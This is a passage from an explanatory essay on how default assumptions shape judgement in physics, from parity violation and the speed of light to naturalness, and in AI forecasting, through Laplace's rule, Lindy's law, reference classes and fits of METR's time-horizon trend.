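Physicists sometimes keep their default assumption without finding a fault in the experiment that challenges it. The DAMA collaboration has reported a signal that rises and falls over the year, as a dark matter signal might, with a significance of 8.9 standard deviations. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) says that very few physicists think the detector is seeing dark matter. It argues that a single surprising number is weak evidence, however small its stated uncertainty, because that uncertainty covers only the errors somebody thought of.

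### A symmetry that nobody had checked

Until 1957 physicists assumed that the mirror image of any physical process is also a possible process. They called this conservation of parity, and the assumption had worked well for decades in the study of atoms and nuclei.

In the 1950s, the assumption that parity is conserved led to a puzzle. Two particles, then called tau and theta, had the same mass and lifetime, which suggested that they were one particle. But one decayed into three pions and the other into two, and a single particle could not do both if parity was conserved. In *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions* (1956), Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang reviewed the evidence for the assumption. They found plenty for the electromagnetic force and the strong force, which holds nuclei together, but none for the weak force, which causes these decays. Experimenters had studied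 weak decays for years but had never measured anything that would have come out differently if parity was not conserved.

Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then tested parity by cooling radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and using a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei. In a mirror placed alongside a spinning nucleus, the spin appears reversed, but an electron that leaves upward still leaves upward. If parity held, equal numbers of electrons would therefore leave along the direction of the spin and against it. Wu's group found that more left against it. Within days, another group used muons to confirm that parity fails.

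Good physicists had been confident that weak interactions would not violate parity. Wolfgang Pauli wrote in January 1957 that he was ready to bet a large sum on a symmetric result, and Richard Feynman had given a colleague odds of 50 to 1 against a violation. Feynman had nevertheless raised the question at a 1956 conference, on behalf of another physicist. His prior of about 2% did no harm, because he still wanted the experiment done and Wu's result was clear enough to overwhelm it.

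However, the default assumption that parity is conserved had probably slowed physicists down. In 1928 Richard Cox and two colleagues had scattered electrons from radioactive decay and found an asymmetry they could not explain. Physicists later recognised it as a likely sign of parity violation, but at the time nobody had a theory of the weak force, and it was easy to suspect the apparatus.

Before 1957 a physicist might have felt as sure of parity conservation as of relativity, and for similar reasons, such as elegance and a long record of success. But the tests of relativity had come closer to the case in dispute, the weak force. Many of them bore on neutrinos, while the successes of parity conservation all came from other forces.

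### When expectation reaches the instrument

In these cases scientists disagreed about what a result meant, but expectations can also influence the result itself. Thomas Kuhn joked that the fifth law of thermodynamics is that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result". Bokulich and Bocchi explain in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* that Kuhn thought scientists normally hold the theory fixed and work on the apparatus until the two are in "reasonable agreement", and that they inevitably judge their instruments partly by whether the results fit existing theory. Scientists then decide that an experiment is finished partly because it gives the answer they expected.

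The best-known example is Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge, which he made by watching oil drops move through air. His value was about 0.6% too low because he had the wrong figure for the air's viscosity. Feynman later said that each of the next measurements was a little higher than the one before. He thought researchers had searched harder for mistakes when their values were far above Millikan's than when they were close to it.

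SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects published values, which show little of the gradual rise from Millikan's value that Feynman described. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's value was 1.592 and the modern one is 1.602. X-ray measurements, which did not depend on the viscosity of air, matched Millikan's value in 1928 but gave 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931, slightly above the modern value. Only two of the experiments that avoided oil drops look influenced by Millikan's value, and the error range of one of them includes the modern value. The list may be incomplete, but Feynman gave no source for his story, which still became a standard example of bias.

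Millikan wrote that he had used every drop from 60 consecutive days, but his notebook shows that he left some out. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, says that he excluded a few only because their charges were too far from what he expected. Ashworth, in *Robert Millikan*, reports that historians have largely cleared him, because the omitted measurements were uncertain and including them would still have given a result close to the correct value.

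Measurements of the speed of light show the effect Feynman described more convincingly. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, traces these values, which researchers obtained in different ways:

| Year and method | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|
| 1935, rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937, modulated light | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940, modulated light | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941, modulated light | 299,776 ± 14 |
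| 1947, radio waves in a metal cavity | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949, radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |

Four measurements of the speed of light agreed on a figure about 17 km/s below the modern value of 299,792.458 km/s. In 1957 Raymond Birge, who compiled the recommended values of physical constants, reviewed eight results from the same period. They came from six investigators using four methods, and they agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied they should. He concluded that an experimenter whose first results are far from the accepted value looks for errors until the results come close to it, and then stops looking.

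Birge had contributed to the problem by sorting the 1935 data into good and bad observations and calculating the uncertainty of 6 from the good ones alone. With all the data, the uncertainty would have been about 13, and the modern value would have been only 1.3 standard deviations away.

People whose distance measurements had to match the ground, whatever earlier laboratories had found, helped to correct the official speed of light. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals, and they found that the official speed gave systematic errors. Carl Aslakson found a similar mismatch between American radar distances and ground surveys. After checking his equipment and calculations, he worked out, as a last resort, the speed of light that would remove the mismatch. Mary Jane Camplair at the Army Map Service had independently got almost the same answer.

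Experimental results can also agree with a prediction that is wrong. Jeng notes that the Einstein–de Haas experiment at first agreed with its prediction and only later missed it by a factor of two. Einstein and de Haas expected a value of 1 and reported 1.02 ± 0.10, though the true value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his work and reported between 1.1 and 1.4.

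Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, looked at historical measurements more generally and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. Unforeseen errors would have the same effect, so this alone does not prove that experimenters were steering towards an expected answer. Jeng points to an exception they found as the more telling case. Physicists had compared two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, whose ratio should have been exactly one if every calibration was right. Given the stated errors, there was only a 1 in 200 chance that the results would fall so close to one.

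Isaac argues that this kind of history justifies blind analysis, in which researchers settle their calculations before they can see the answer.

### Naturalness meets the Large Hadron Collider

Some untested assumptions concern what a good theory looks like. Particle physicists have long preferred "natural" theories, in which large numbers do not have to cancel almost exactly to leave a small one. For about thirty years, this preference shaped what they expected from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN.

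The concern was the mass of the Higgs boson. In quantum theory, other particles contribute to the square of this mass, and their contributions grow with the square of the energy up to which the existing theory holds. If new particles first appear at around 1 TeV, which the LHC can reach, the contributions are roughly as large as the squared mass itself and nothing has to cancel. If they first appear at 10 TeV, the contributions are 100 times larger. If nothing new appears until the Planck energy of about 10¹⁶ TeV, where gravity becomes strong, the contributions are 10³² times larger, and the theory's other numbers must cancel them to one part in 10³².

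Supersymmetry avoids this by giving every known particle a partner whose contribution cancels most of the original's. It works well only if the partners are not too heavy. In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice proposed a measure of how badly a theory falls short:

Δ = | ∂ ln m_Z² / ∂ ln a |

Here m_Z is the mass of the Z boson, which the theory has to reproduce, and *a* is one of the theory's basic parameters. If Δ is 10, changing *a* by 1% changes the predicted m_Z² by 10%. Barbieri and Giudice took 10 as a reasonable maximum, but the physics did not require that number.

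Physicists at the LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012 but have found no superpartners. Many searches have excluded a gluon superpartner with a mass up to about 2 TeV. The simple supersymmetric theories that survive often need a fine-tuning measure Δ in the hundreds.

Defenders of naturalness can point to earlier successes. In 1974 Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used a related argument to estimate the mass of the charm quark shortly before experimenters found the particle. The energy of empty space is a serious counterexample, since it is more than fifty orders of magnitude smaller than the same reasoning suggests. Defenders also say that the preference is about more than beauty, because physicists can usually describe large things without knowing the details of very small ones, and an unnatural Higgs mass would be an exception. In their view, the LHC has ruled out the simplest natural theories,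 but others may involve particles that are heavier or that the LHC would miss.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder rejects the premise of the naturalness argument. In *Lost in Math* (2018), she says that a precise cancellation is improbable only relative to some probability distribution over the possible values of nature's constants, and that physicists have observed only one set of constants. They therefore chose the distribution without being able to measure it. Giudice, once a leading advocate of naturalness, titled a 2017 essay *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era*.

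The LHC's results count as evidence against naturalness, although defenders are right that they cannot refute it in general. Suppose a physicist thought the LHC had an 80% chance of finding new particles if naturalness held, and no chance otherwise. Finding none should divide her odds on naturalness by five. If she instead decides afterwards that the chance was always 20%, her odds fall by only a fifth. Because physicists never agreed on how much cancellation was too much, it is hard to tell which of them have revised their estimates in this way.

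### Seven things to do with an anomaly

In 1993 the psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer listed seven ways scientists and science students respond to data that conflict with their theories. Most of the examples here are from the cases above.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | A physicist does not read a paper that attacks relativity |
| Reject the data | Physicists assume that OPERA's timing was wrong |
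| Exclude the data from the theory's subject | Physicists leave the jittering of pollen particles in water to biologists |
| Hold the data in abeyance | Astronomers keep using Newton's theory after the searches for Vulcan fail |
| Reinterpret the data | Physicists accept DAMA's yearly cycle but doubt that dark matter causes it |
| Make a peripheral change to the theory | Le Verrier adds a planet beyond Uranus |
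| Change the theory | Physicists give up parity conservation for the weak force |

Only the last two responses change the theory, but the others are not necessarily stubborn. The list describes what people do, and whether a response is right depends on the case. Rejecting OPERA's result was right. Adding a planet, a peripheral change to the theory, was right for Uranus's orbit and wrong for Mercury's.

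Kuhn came closest to saying when scientists should stop setting an anomaly aside. He believed that the overwhelming majority of discrepancies disappear on closer scrutiny, so scientists should first suspect the apparatus or the approximations. An anomaly may bring on a crisis if it persists after the measurements are stable and researchers have fully investigated the approximations. What counts as a discrepancy also depends on the field. Bokulich and Bocchi cite his examples of spectroscopy, where agreement meant matching the first six or eight digits, and theoretical work on the brightness of stars, where agreement within a factor of ten could be good enough.

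Kuhn, an experienced observer of physics, believed that most discrepancies vanish. A count could check this claim, but he didn't have one.

### Private reasons and public arguments

In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), Michael Strevens offers an explanation of how science makes progress even though scientists rely so much on untested assumptions. He argues that scientists may be guided in private by beauty, philosophy, religion or ambition, but that they follow an "iron rule" that requires them to settle their disputes by empirical tests and keep every other kind of argument out of official publications.

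Strevens admits that the rule is in a way irrational, because it makes scientists leave out considerations that may be good. He thinks it works because people can argue about philosophy forever without changing their minds, whereas the rule pushes them to spend years on tedious measurements they would otherwise skip. Two physicists with opposite priors can still agree to put cobalt in a magnetic field and count the electrons it emits.

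His account fits the parity case well, since Pauli put his opinion of the outcome in a letter and Wu's paper reported counts. It fits other cases less well. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that seemed to contradict Einstein's special relativity and favour rival theories. Einstein replied in a scientific journal the next year that he thought the rivals improbable, because their assumptions did not come from a theory that covered a wider range of phenomena. His argument against the anomaly was non-empirical, and he was right, since later work showed that Kaufmann's experiment could not decide between the theories. Physicists also argued openly for naturalness for decades, though mostly to decide what to look for.

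Private judgement can also enter the public record through the data. A reader of Millikan's paper could not tell which drops he had left out or why. The iron rule governs the arguments scientists publish, but much of the bias in measured values of physical constants arose earlier, when an experimenter decided that the apparatus was working.

### Which papers to ignore

Scientists also have to decide which claims deserve any attention. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how the sociologist Harry Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that claimed their standard detectors could not work. A physics professor had written the paper, and one respondent called it "professionally done", but all the respondents recognised it as fringe and decided not to study it further.

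The physicists' reasons for dismissing the paper had little to do with its equations. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had few scientific accomplishments. Both the journal and the paper seemed to draw on a closed circle of people who cited each other. The style was wrong in ways the physicists found hard to specify. The paper also attacked relativity, a topic they considered long out of date. These reasons are mostly default assumptions about which papers tend to be worth reading, and Collins thinks physicists pick them up largely by talking with other experts.

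The respondents knew that this was risky, and one mentioned the danger of "missing an unknown Einstein". But a physicist who checked every such paper would have no time for anything else. Experts do make exceptions. When Joseph Weber, a respected pioneer of the field, claimed that his detectors were orders of magnitude more sensitive than others believed, his colleagues considered the idea. This makes reputation a substitute for evidence and puts outsiders at a disadvantage even when they are right.

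Preprint servers, where physicists post papers before journals review them, screen submissions more formally. *Automating the Horae* (2016) reports that arXiv, the main one, rejected just under 1% of physics submissions outright between July 2014 and June 2015. The Nobel laureate Brian Josephson has accused arXiv of blacklisting. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, denied that it targets particular authors but acknowledged that its system flags papers on topics physicists abandoned long ago. *Non-standard Models and the Sociology of Cosmology* (2013) claims that committees reject unorthodox work after reading only the title and abstract.

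Neither side can show how often this screening goes wrong, and every case in this history has the same limitation. Neptune, parity and OPERA are famous because of how they turned out, and writers choose them to make a point. For every researcher like Wu, there may be thousands whose odd results came from equipment faults and were never written about. If physicists dismissed 1,000 anomalies and were right about 999, a history of famous mistakes would contain only the one they got wrong. Readers cannot learn from such a history how often a default is right, or even whether scientists are too stubborn or too easily impressed.

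Nobody has counted the anomalies that scientists rightly ignored. A fair count would start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. One possible list is the papers that arXiv turned away in 2014 and 2015, since someone could now check whether any of them turned out to be right.

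## Forecasting from ignorance: Laplace's rule, Lindy's law and reference classes

AGI has not yet arrived, so forecasters can't estimate its probability by counting past cases. Some start with what a person who knew almost nothing should believe, then update as evidence comes in. These methods can give probabilities from under 1% to over 20% for AGI by the same date, depending on choices that the evidence doesn't settle, so they are less neutral than they look.

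### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before any observations every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. Adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days with a sunrise gives the same figure.

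Davidson applied this rule to AGI in March 2021, when he worked for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. Each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research is usually said to have begun, counts as one attempt. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. For the 16 years to 2036 the rule gives

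1 − (65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 65/81 ≈ 20%

Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. If each attempt takes a year, the researchers at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson makes this calculation in order to reject it. Spreading belief evenly over the possibilities also requires deciding what they are, and here the ten-year figure depends on how long an attempt lasts. It falls to 83% if each attempt takes two years and rises to 99% if each takes a month.

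### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule and let the forecaster choose four inputs.

| Input | What it means | Laplace's rule for AGI | Davidson's central choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | Chance of success on the first attempt | 1/2 | 1/300 for a one-year attempt |
| Virtual successes | How slowly failures lower that chance | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | When failures begin to count | 1956 | Mostly 1956 |
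| Trial definition | What counts as one attempt | A year | A year, a 1% rise in total researcher-years, or a 1% rise in the most computing used to develop an AI system |

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(N + n/v). Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/100 and sees 50 failures. Her estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with 0.1, and 1/105 with 10. Davidson chose v by asking which change seemed reasonable. He thought 1/600 was an overreaction and 1/105 too small a change, and he preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

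With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

For 64 failed years and 16 years ahead, this is 16/(N + 79).

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% |

Every row uses the same 64 failures, which lower an initial annual chance of 1/2 to 1/66 but an initial chance of 1/300 only to 1/364. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how hard the forecaster thought AGI would be before anyone had tried to build it.

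Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from four groups of cases. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Because he had picked successes, he cautiously gave AGI a 25% chance in its first century of research, which corresponds to 1/300. The data on notable mathematical conjectures were better and suggested about 1/170, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested a figure below 1/130. Finally, he argued that scientists in 2020 were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies, and that a first-trial probability above 1/100 for each would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. He called all four arguments fairly weak.

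The definition of a trial matters almost as much. Davidson's central estimate was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted growth in research effort, and 15% when he counted growth in computing. The last two are higher because he expected both quantities to grow quickly, which means more trials in the 16 years to 2036. He gave each definition an initial weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. After allowing for the failures up to 2020, he arrived at about 8% for AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

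### Hanson's review and the constant chance

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed Davidson's work before publication. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting papers that state every assumption in the introduction with papers whose readers have to search for them. Hanson feared that Davidson's framework left out too many important details, and that this would make the early part of the forecast the least accurate. If the true distribution is a hump and the model's distribution falls steadily from the start, the two may have similar medians but very different probabilities for the first few years.

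The difference can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true distribution for AGI's arrival is a bell curve centred on 2080 with a standard deviation of 20 years. The probability of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is a little over 1%, whereas a distribution of Davidson's form with the same median gives 21%. Hanson was more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate a median, but Davidson's main result was the probability of AGI in the near future.

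Much of the early probability comes from the assumption that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success. Each failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of that chance, so the first year of AI research is the most likely year for AGI to arrive under this model. Davidson agreed that this was unrealistic and tried two extensions. In one, AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own prior. The chance of completing them all starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that requiring several achievements relaxes the constant-chance assumption. In the other extension, researchers have to complete a series of steps in order, which keeps the early chance low for longer.

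The extensions changed Davidson's forecast surprisingly little. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, requiring two achievements raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. He kept the chance of success in the first century the same, so lowering the probability for the 1950s and 1960s raised it for later decades. He also assumed nothing about how many achievements were still missing in 2020, so the model left open the possibility that only one remained.

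This answers the objection to a constant chance, but only part of Hanson's objection. A forecaster who could see in 2020 that several achievements were missing had reason to give a lower probability, and the model did not include that information. Davidson acknowledged that his near-term figures were too high for this reason. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Given the same growth in researchers and computing, it would fall by that amount whether AI systems had stagnated or improved greatly, because the model's only measure of progress is whether anyone has built AGI.

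### Lindy's law

Laplace's rule is closely related to a popular rule about how long things last. If the attempts become shorter and shorter, the chance that something which has lasted t years will last at least another s years approaches

t / (t + s)

After 64 years without AGI, the formula gives a 64/80, or 80%, chance of no AGI in the next 16 years, which leaves the same 20% chance of AGI as before. The formula is one version of Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians traded theories about show-business careers.

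The physicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in 1993 by assuming that an observer sees something at a random moment in its lifetime. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If it is t years old, it will last at least another s years only if that share is no more than t/(t + s), and the chance of this is also t/(t + s).

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander used Lindy's law to argue about AI progress. He accepted that every exponential trend eventually flattens, but denied that anyone can infer from this when a trend will flatten. He thought the best way to find out was to understand what drives the trend, and proposed Lindy's law as the default for people who do not trust any such model. He illustrated the law with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000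 years ago and another that last erupted 10 minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt much sooner. The formula gives it a 60/70 chance, or about 86%, of erupting within the hour.

Alexander dated the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old. He concluded that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", with a 22% chance, or 2/(7 + 2), of ending within two years.

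### When did the trend begin?

The answer depends heavily on the start date, which Alexander admitted people choose somewhat arbitrarily. Two other dates are at least as easy to defend: 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and drew much of the field into deep learning, and September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

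| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, deep learning | 14 years | about 12% | 2040 |
| 2019, scaling of language models | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| September 2024, reasoning models | 1.7 years | 54% | early 2028 |

Alexander's own version of the rule uses the time since a trend last changed shape. If progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, the last row applies, and the trend is more likely than not to change within two years. That change could be a slowdown or another acceleration, because the rule does not predict its direction.

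"On average" also needs care, because this distribution has no finite mean. Very long runs are improbable, but long enough to pull the average up without limit. For a trend that has lasted seven years, the mean further duration is about 35 years if runs are capped at 1,000 years, and about 83 years if they are capped at a million. Alexander's seven years can only be the median, which is the word he used for the geysers.

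Lindy's law also suits things that do not age. A play that has run for 50 years may well run for another 50, but an 80-year-old person will not live another 80. AI progress might age if each advance needs several times as much money, electricity and data as the one before, because it would then use up the resources it depends on. But researchers have repeatedly found new methods when old ones stopped yielding gains. A forecaster needs to know something about AI to decide whether its progress is more like the play or the person, but the rule was meant for people without that knowledge.

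Davidson warned in 2021 that this kind of reasoning tends to underestimate how long things last. For example, a month-old building shouldn't be expected to come down in another month, since most buildings last much longer. If a forecaster in 2019 expected a trend like this one to last about ten years, the first-trial probability in Davidson's formula would be 1/11. After seven years, the chance of the trend ending within two more would be 2/19, or about 11%. Using half a virtual success instead of one would also roughly halve Alexander's 22%.

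The idea of a random moment is also a problem. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that more people become interested in the timing of AI as it approaches. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of all the people who ever ask the question will ask it during the last doubling. If the number doubles every five years, someone who considers herself a random member of this group should assign a 50% chance to AGI within five years.

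Without that adjustment, Lindy's law gives a very different answer. By 2026 the world had gone 70 years without AGI since Dartmouth, so the median date for its arrival is 2096. The same rule, applied to the trend in AI progress since 2019, predicts rapid improvement until about 2033. If seven more years of rapid improvement would be enough to produce AGI, the two forecasts conflict, and the rule provides no basis for choosing whether to apply it to the absence of AGI or to the progress towards it.

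### Choosing a reference class

People who use history to avoid this kind of problem have to choose which past cases to use. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the term "outside view" for looking at how similar cases turned out instead of reasoning from the details of the case at hand. He had once joined a team that expected to write a school textbook in about two years but took eight. During the project, he asked a colleague about similar teams, and the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

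Hanson argued for an outside view of AI in a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a self-improving AI might rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson's reference class was the arrival of farming and industry, each of which made the world economy grow far faster. He thought, by analogy, that another such change might come within about a century and make the economy double in weeks.

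He also asked researchers in different branches of AI how far their branch had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. Typical answers were 5 to 10%, with no sign of speeding up, which suggests that reaching human ability takes 200 to 400 years in total. These percentages were intuitions. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy, gave 5% for her subject. Language models have since solved many of the letter puzzles used in analogy research, although people dispute how well this ability generalises.

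Forecasts from the two reference classes differ by centuries. Hanson can accept both because he expects the economic change to come from computer emulations of human brains, well before anyone designs a comparable AI by hand. But a cheap enough emulation would count as AGI on Davidson's definition, so Hanson relies on an inside view about brain emulation to reconcile the two outside views.

Yudkowsky objected that the outside view works for the next textbook because it is shaped by the same causes as earlier ones. He thought an AI that redesigns itself would be so unlike farming or industry that their history would be a poor guide to it. He also complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end arguments, by naming a reference class and refusing to discuss whether it fits. Hanson replied that people with a detailed theory of an unprecedented event usually trust it too much, and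 that they should first show that its concepts work on familiar cases. Both warnings are reasonable, but neither identifies the right reference class for AGI.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures group, proposed that forecasters stop using the term "outside view". He had seen people apply it to counting similar cases, but also to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models and distrusting ideas that sound strange. Most of the evidence that outside views improve forecasts came from counting similar cases, but people were giving the other methods the same credit. He advised forecasters to name the method they were using. This would not end the dispute about reference classes, but it would make clear when a forecaster had counted similar cases.

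Even when a forecaster counts past cases empirically, the judgment that AGI belongs with them may not be empirical. Davidson's reviewers suggested comparing AGI with hard business problems, or with ancient ambitions such as immortality, cheap gold from lead and flying to the Moon. Even within the class he considered most relevant, ambitious technologies that scientific fields try to build, Davidson could justify first-trial probabilities from 1/3000 to 1/50. If each year from 1956 counts as one attempt, these give chances of AGI by 2036 that differ by a factor of 24. Researchers could test whether a feature such as ambition or economic impact predicts how long technologies take to develop. Until they do, a forecaster who picks a class because AGI seems to fit it is relying on a non-empirical prior.

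### When an ignorance prior is worth using

These methods can still do better than unaided intuition, especially when the intuition is very confident. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI progress will flatten within a year. For a trend that has lasted seven years, Lindy's law gives a 1/8 chance of that, or odds of 1 to 7. To justify odds of 9 to 1, they would need evidence that is 63 times as probable if the trend is about to end as if it is not. Even if the trend is dated from September 2024, the evidence would have to be about 15 times as probable. One disappointing model is unlikely to be evidence that strong. Someone who is 99% sure that the trend will last another ten years also needs strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 140 if the trend began in 2019 and about 70 if it began in 2012.

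Davidson's framework also shows the weakness of an argument people sometimes make, that AGI must be far away because researchers have failed to build it for so long. He found that these failures alone could not justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036, even when he counted attempts from 5000 BC and gave less weight to years in which technology advanced slowly. Someone who gives 1% must also have believed, before counting the failures, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years from the start of AI research. That belief may be reasonable, but it means the decades of failure are not the main reason for the 1%.

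An ignorance prior is most useful when any reasonable choice of inputs leads to the same conclusion, as in these cases. It is of little use when the answer depends heavily on that choice, or when better information exists, as in Davidson's example of an iPhone whose release date Apple has already announced. Davidson also thinks forecasters should usually prefer a direct measure of progress if they have one, such as the number of transistors on a chip. METR's time horizons are such a measure for AI, but extrapolating them requires assuming a shape for the trend.

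## Assumptions about the shape of the trend

METR's time horizons could level off, keep doubling at a steady rate, or double in less and less time. The data so far fit all three reasonably well, and forecasts several years ahead depend mostly on which one the forecaster assumes.

### Four curves that fit the same data

In February 2026 Moss reanalysed METR's results with a method that testing specialists use for exams. When 200 students answer 50 questions, the number of correct answers is a crude measure of ability, because it ignores how hard each question was and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. The method estimates all of these together. Moss treated AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions, so that the probability of a model solving a task is

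P(success) = σ( a × (θ − b) ), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Moss assumed that average difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs, so ability can be converted into a time horizon. Finally, Moss tried four curves for how ability grows with a model's release date. A straight line means steady exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic and a power law both came out faster than exponential, and the fourth curve levels off.

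All four curves had a Brier score of about 0.067. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The curves also scored nearly the same on a second measure, which tests how well each one predicts results left out of the fit.

The first three curves eventually pass any threshold, but the saturating curve almost never reaches tasks that take a person a month. Moss estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person 125 years, a level meant to correspond to a fully automated programmer. With equal weight on the quadratic and the power law, the average date was April 2031. Changing the definition of "80% success" moved that date to June 2030 and moved the straight line's date by about 1.7 years. These shifts are small compared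 with the difference between reaching that level in the early 2030s and never reaching it.

One of METR's researchers replied that the other curves would probably fit badly if Moss included models going back to 2019. Moss added them, and the curves' scores still hardly differed, although no smooth curve fit well around a bend in the data near 2024. A gentle curve is hard to detect partly because the data are noisy. Tasks that take people equally long vary so much in difficulty for AI that a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as a typical task that takes people 4.7 times longer.

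### Expecting a plateau

Nobody thinks that time horizons can double forever. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that the slowdown may be close. They fitted an S-curve, which steepens until its inflection point and then flattens, to METR's estimates for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at June 6, 2025.

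Much of the difference between METR's trend and Ge and colleagues' probably comes from how they measured errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, where a 20% error is 0.4 minutes for a model with a 2-minute horizon and 32 minutes for one with a 160-minute horizon. After squaring, the second error counts 6,400 times as much, so the last few models largely determine the curve.

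They also proposed a model with a reason for the plateau built in:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a language model gets mainly from its size and training data, and "reasoning" is what a reasoning model gains from its extra training. Each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues thought base ability had levelled off because scaling became too expensive, and that reasoning had kept the overall trend going since OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024. They expected reasoning to slow too, because new technologies often improve fastest just after their introduction. Their fit put the inflection points at November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They also proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as each component matures, and levels off after the last one.

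They acknowledged that their model assumes progress will plateau without another major breakthrough. They also assumed, rather than inferred from the data, that there are only two components, and a third would delay the plateau. They presented the model as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast and did not claim to have refuted it.

*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the policy think tank FAI, says that new models released by OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the paper appeared debunked it "in real time". This criticism is fair when applied to the single S-curve. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so an inflection point in mid-2025, when METR's estimates for the best models were around an hour and a half, implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the new models,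 and even the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

The two-part model is harder to dismiss, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially. That counts against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for tasks that a computer can check. A defender could still attribute the continued improvement to a new breakthrough. Ge and colleagues did not define what would count as one, so it is hard to say what would refute their model.

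The update also included tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show low ability at one point in time, which is compatible with any trend. Repeating the same tasks on later models would show whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding.

### Steady doubling, at an uncertain speed

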